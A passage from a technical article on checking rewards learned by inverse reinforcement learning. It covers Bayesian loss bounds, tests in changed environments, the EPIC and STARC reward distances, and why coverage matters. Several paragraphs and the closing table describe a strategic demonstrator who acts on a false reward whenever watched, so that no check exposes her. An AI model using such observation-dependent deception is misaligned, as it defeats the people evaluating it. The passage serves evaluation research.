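The true loss was below the Bayesian bound in 98 per cent of trials. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. With these rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so all three figures in the last column are useless as bounds. But the older bound holds for every reward within the feature class, while the Bayesian one depends on the assumed prior and model of the demonstrator, both of which were close to the truth in this experiment.

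A driving experiment shows how judging policies by their distance from the demonstrated features can go wrong. In the single demonstration, the demonstrator changed lanes at random and avoided all collisions. Brown and Niekum compared the Bayesian bound with the largest gap between the policy and the demonstration in any one feature expectation, which bounds the loss if the demonstrator is optimal.

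| Policy | Collisions | Largest feature gap | Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature gap ranks the safe policy worst of the three, even behind the one that tries to hit cars. The safe policy stays in the right lane, and because the car spends far more time in lanes than in collisions, the lane features account for most of the gap. The Bayesian bound ranks the policies correctly because it also uses the action the demonstrator chose in each situation.

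A badly wrong $\beta$ can make the bound badly wrong. Suppose the demonstrator takes route A seven times out of ten, and the learner initially thinks that A is equally likely to be better or worse than B by 1. After these ten choices, the odds that A is better are $e^{4\beta}$ to 1, which is 1.5 to 1 for $\beta = 0.1$, 55 to 1 for $\beta = 1$, and more than $10^{86}$ to 1 for $\beta = 50$. When Brown and Niekum made their demonstrators take a random action 20 per cent of the time, the bound with $\beta = 50$ was often lower than the true loss, while values above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds. Brown and Niekum leave open how to choose $\beta$ for a real demonstrator, so a careful tester would try several values and take the highest bound.

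A tester can also compute the losses for the environment where the policy will run, which can expose ambiguity that was harmless in the original environment. The courier's ordinary behaviour shows only that the shortcut is worth 1 on average. Suppose every pair of dry and flood rewards between −10 and 10 with this average is equally plausible. With floods on 10 per cent of days, taking the shortcut loses nothing under any of these pairs. After the drain collapses and floods occur on 50 per cent of days, the shortcut is the better route under only 56 per cent of the pairs, and the 95 per cent bound on the loss is 3.44.

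If the bound is too high, the learner can ask for more demonstrations. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the bound to choose which ones to request, and *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses similar bounds to decide when there are enough. The learner can also change its policy to lower the bound. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, a demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. The most likely reward made red only slightly worse, so its best policy crossed some red cells. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one state at a time, always choosing the change that lowered the bound most, and ended with a policy that avoided red.

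The method's heaviest computation is solving a planning problem for every sampled reward. The method covers only rewards that the features can express, so if a feature is missing, it can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Collect a different kind of evidence

The fourth check changes the environment, because more demonstrations from the same one can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour there. The tester uses the learned reward to predict what the demonstrator will do in the new environment, then compares that prediction with what the demonstrator does.

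This can be very informative. Suppose the courier is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ and the shortcut now floods on half of all days. The learned reward predicts that she'll take it 99.3 per cent of the time, while the true reward predicts 4.7 per cent. A single day on which she takes the main road is about 142 times as probable under the true reward as under the learned one. The best environment to try is one in which the remaining plausible rewards lead to different actions. Swapping the colours of the two cubes was such a test, and it revealed learned rewards that depended on colour instead of size.

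If changing the environment is impractical, the tester can ask for comparisons. One honest answer to "Would you rather take the main road or a flooded shortcut?" distinguishes the courier's two rewards, because a flooded shortcut is worth −8 under one and 10 under the other. The tester can also use corrections, in which a person interrupts the agent and shows what it should have done. Corrections provide evidence from states the agent reaches, including ones the demonstrator would never have entered.

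A strategic demonstrator can pass all these tests by acting on the same false reward every time. If the courier wants the learner to believe that floods are good, she can keep taking the shortcut after the drain collapses. The two environments then exactly identify the reward she is pretending to have. To do this, she has to know when somebody is watching, work out what the false reward would recommend in each test, and lose 3 per day compared with taking the main road. She loses nothing by answering comparisons falsely, so choices with real consequences are better evidence.

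Some deceivers would find it harder to behave consistently across environments. The ranger in the method of Chirra and colleagues has to mix her true reward and the misleading one differently in each environment to keep her return above the floor, so an observer who watched her in two environments might notice that no single reward explains her behaviour in both. Chirra and colleagues did not test this. The cashier is harder to catch because she loses little by behaving honestly and can keep it up in every shop with a camera.

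### Measure the distance between two rewards

The usual way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a new agent on it and see how the agent behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward can fail this test because the training went wrong, and that a bad reward can pass it while the agent's behavior is still right. For example, if a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward swaps B and C, the agent still goes to A. The error appears only when A is closed and the agent goes to C instead of B.

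Their alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two rewards directly. First, it removes potential shaping by putting each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random states and actions. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers the first term and raises the average of $-R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, so the changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $r$ between the two standardised rewards over transitions from a chosen coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

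For example, suppose the learned rewards of the five cells are 1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, so only cell 1's reward is wrong. Because these rewards depend only on the current cell, the standard form depends only on the cell the agent enters. If every destination counts equally, the correlation is 0.24 and the distance is 0.62. If the coverage distribution consists of the demonstrator's own moves, the distance is 0, because the demonstrator never enters cell 1.

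EPIC ignores transition probabilities. Its standard form uses the rewards of impossible moves, such as a jump from one end of the row to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. It proposes DARD, a version that accounts for transition probabilities. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with the related problem of having samples of only a few transitions.

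The STARC metrics, the family that Skalse and Abate used to study ambiguity, remove redistribution over next states as well as shaping. One way to do this replaces each reward by

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return from state $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random. The result is how much better an action is than what $\pi$ does on average. After scaling, the distance between the courier's two rewards is 0 in the usual weather and 1, the maximum, when the shortcut floods on half of all days. The tester should therefore compute it for the environment where the agent will work.

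In return for this dependence, STARC has a stronger guarantee. If the learned reward $\hat R$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then the true return lost by switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ satisfies

$$G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi G(\pi) - \min_\pi G(\pi)\big)\,d(R,\hat R)$$

for a constant $U$ that doesn't depend on the rewards. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. They show that EPIC has neither property when the loss is measured relative to the range of possible returns. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

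Distances between rewards need careful interpretation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that almost all rewards are about 0.5 apart on a STARC scale from 0 to 1, but under its formula two unrelated rewards should be about 0.71 apart, as with EPIC. Estimates from samples can also be much too high. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the real distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the four test rewards correctly.

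All these distances need a reference reward, which people using IRL in practice don't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. If an expensive study produces a proxy within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, a learned reward can be at most $\epsilon$ further from the true reward than from the proxy. Testers can also compare rewards learned with different methods or data and look for a large group that agree. But rewards that omit the same feature or were learned from the same misleading demonstrator can agree and all be wrong.

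### Why a small error can still cause a large loss

Testers often check a learned reward by its average error on held-out data. The reward that is wrong only about cell 1 has an error of 2 there, but its average error is only 0.04 because the demonstrator spends 2 per cent of its discounted time in that cell. If the agent can also stand still, as in the earlier example, the best policy under the true reward has an average return of 8.14. The best policy under the learned reward stays in cell 1 if it starts there and moves to it from cell 2, so its true return is only 1.71.

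A short derivation shows what the average error leaves out. Let $e$ be the average absolute error on the test data. Suppose that neither the best policy for the true reward nor the best one for the learned reward spends more than $K$ times as large a share of its time in any state as the test data do. Each policy's return then differs between the two rewards by at most $Ke/(1-\gamma)$. The learned reward's best policy is at least as good as the other under the learned reward, so

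$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2Ke}{1-\gamma}$$

In the example, the agent spends 38 per cent of its discounted time in cell 1, which is 19 times the demonstrator's share. With $K = 19$, the bound is 15.2, and the actual loss is 6.43. Optimisation increases $K$ because it leads the agent to states whose learned reward is too high. A small error guarantees a small loss only if the test data cover the states the optimised agent will visit.

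The theorem that Gleave and colleagues prove for EPIC has a similar condition. If the coverage distribution gives every transition at least $1/K$ of the probability that either optimal policy gives it at any time step, then

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward. Uniform coverage always meets the condition, but $K$ can then be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. In the five-cell world that is 50, so for a reward of size 1 the loss can be up to 8,000 times the distance. The theorem shows that the loss vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it is far too loose to certify a particular reward.

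Gleave and colleagues tested the coverage problem in a maze where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward called Mirage that equals the true one except near a distant spot, which has a higher reward than the goal. They also tested rewards learned by regression on reward labels, by preference comparison, and by two versions of adversarial IRL (AIRL), a method related to GAIL that is designed to recover a reusable reward. The last column gives the true return of a new agent trained on each reward.

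| Reward | EPIC distance on expert runs | On a mixture of expert and random runs | New agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

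On expert runs, Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward, yet the agent trained on it is one of the worst. The mixture reveals the difference because expert steps get the point past the wall and random steps take it off the usual path. Random steps alone gave a distance of only 0.017.

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, as good as those of policies trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished rewards failed. A tester who looked only at the original policies would have approved both rewards. EPIC was also quick to compute, taking 17 seconds for a rough comparison of a whole set of rewards in a simpler task. However, Gleave and colleagues knew the true reward and built Mirage themselves, so they knew what the coverage distribution had to include.

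### Which check exposes which failure

Some failures in the table below have no effect on anything that the tester can observe, so passing every check doesn't rule them out.

| Failure | Check that would expose it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful policy matches because the learner's features miss the difference | Search for the worst matching policy | A named state of concern that the model includes |
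| Wrong order, lost memory or occasional disasters | Comparison of whole runs | A record of the relevant events, and enough runs |
| Treatment frequencies match but the wrong patients get the treatment | Comparison of runs by context | A separate measurement of the missing context |
| Several rewards fit but disagree in the new environment | Losses under all plausible rewards | A realistic model of the demonstrator |
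| The learner confuses features that always occur together | Second environment or comparisons | A case in which the features separate |
| Wrong assumption about the demonstrator's consistency or discounting | Predictions for a second environment | A change that makes the assumptions disagree |
| The reward is accurate on the data but wrong where an optimising agent goes | Training a new agent, or a reward distance | True outcomes or a reference reward, and broad coverage |
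| The demonstrator sincerely pursues a reward that the user doesn't share | Comparisons answered by the user | A user who can judge the outcomes |
| The demonstrator acts on one false reward whenever somebody is watching | None | Evidence from outside the observed behaviour |
| The demonstrator minimises the learned reward's opposite | None | An assumption about how people pursue what they want |
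| Harm depends on something that nobody records and that never affects the demonstrator | None | Somebody who thinks of it |
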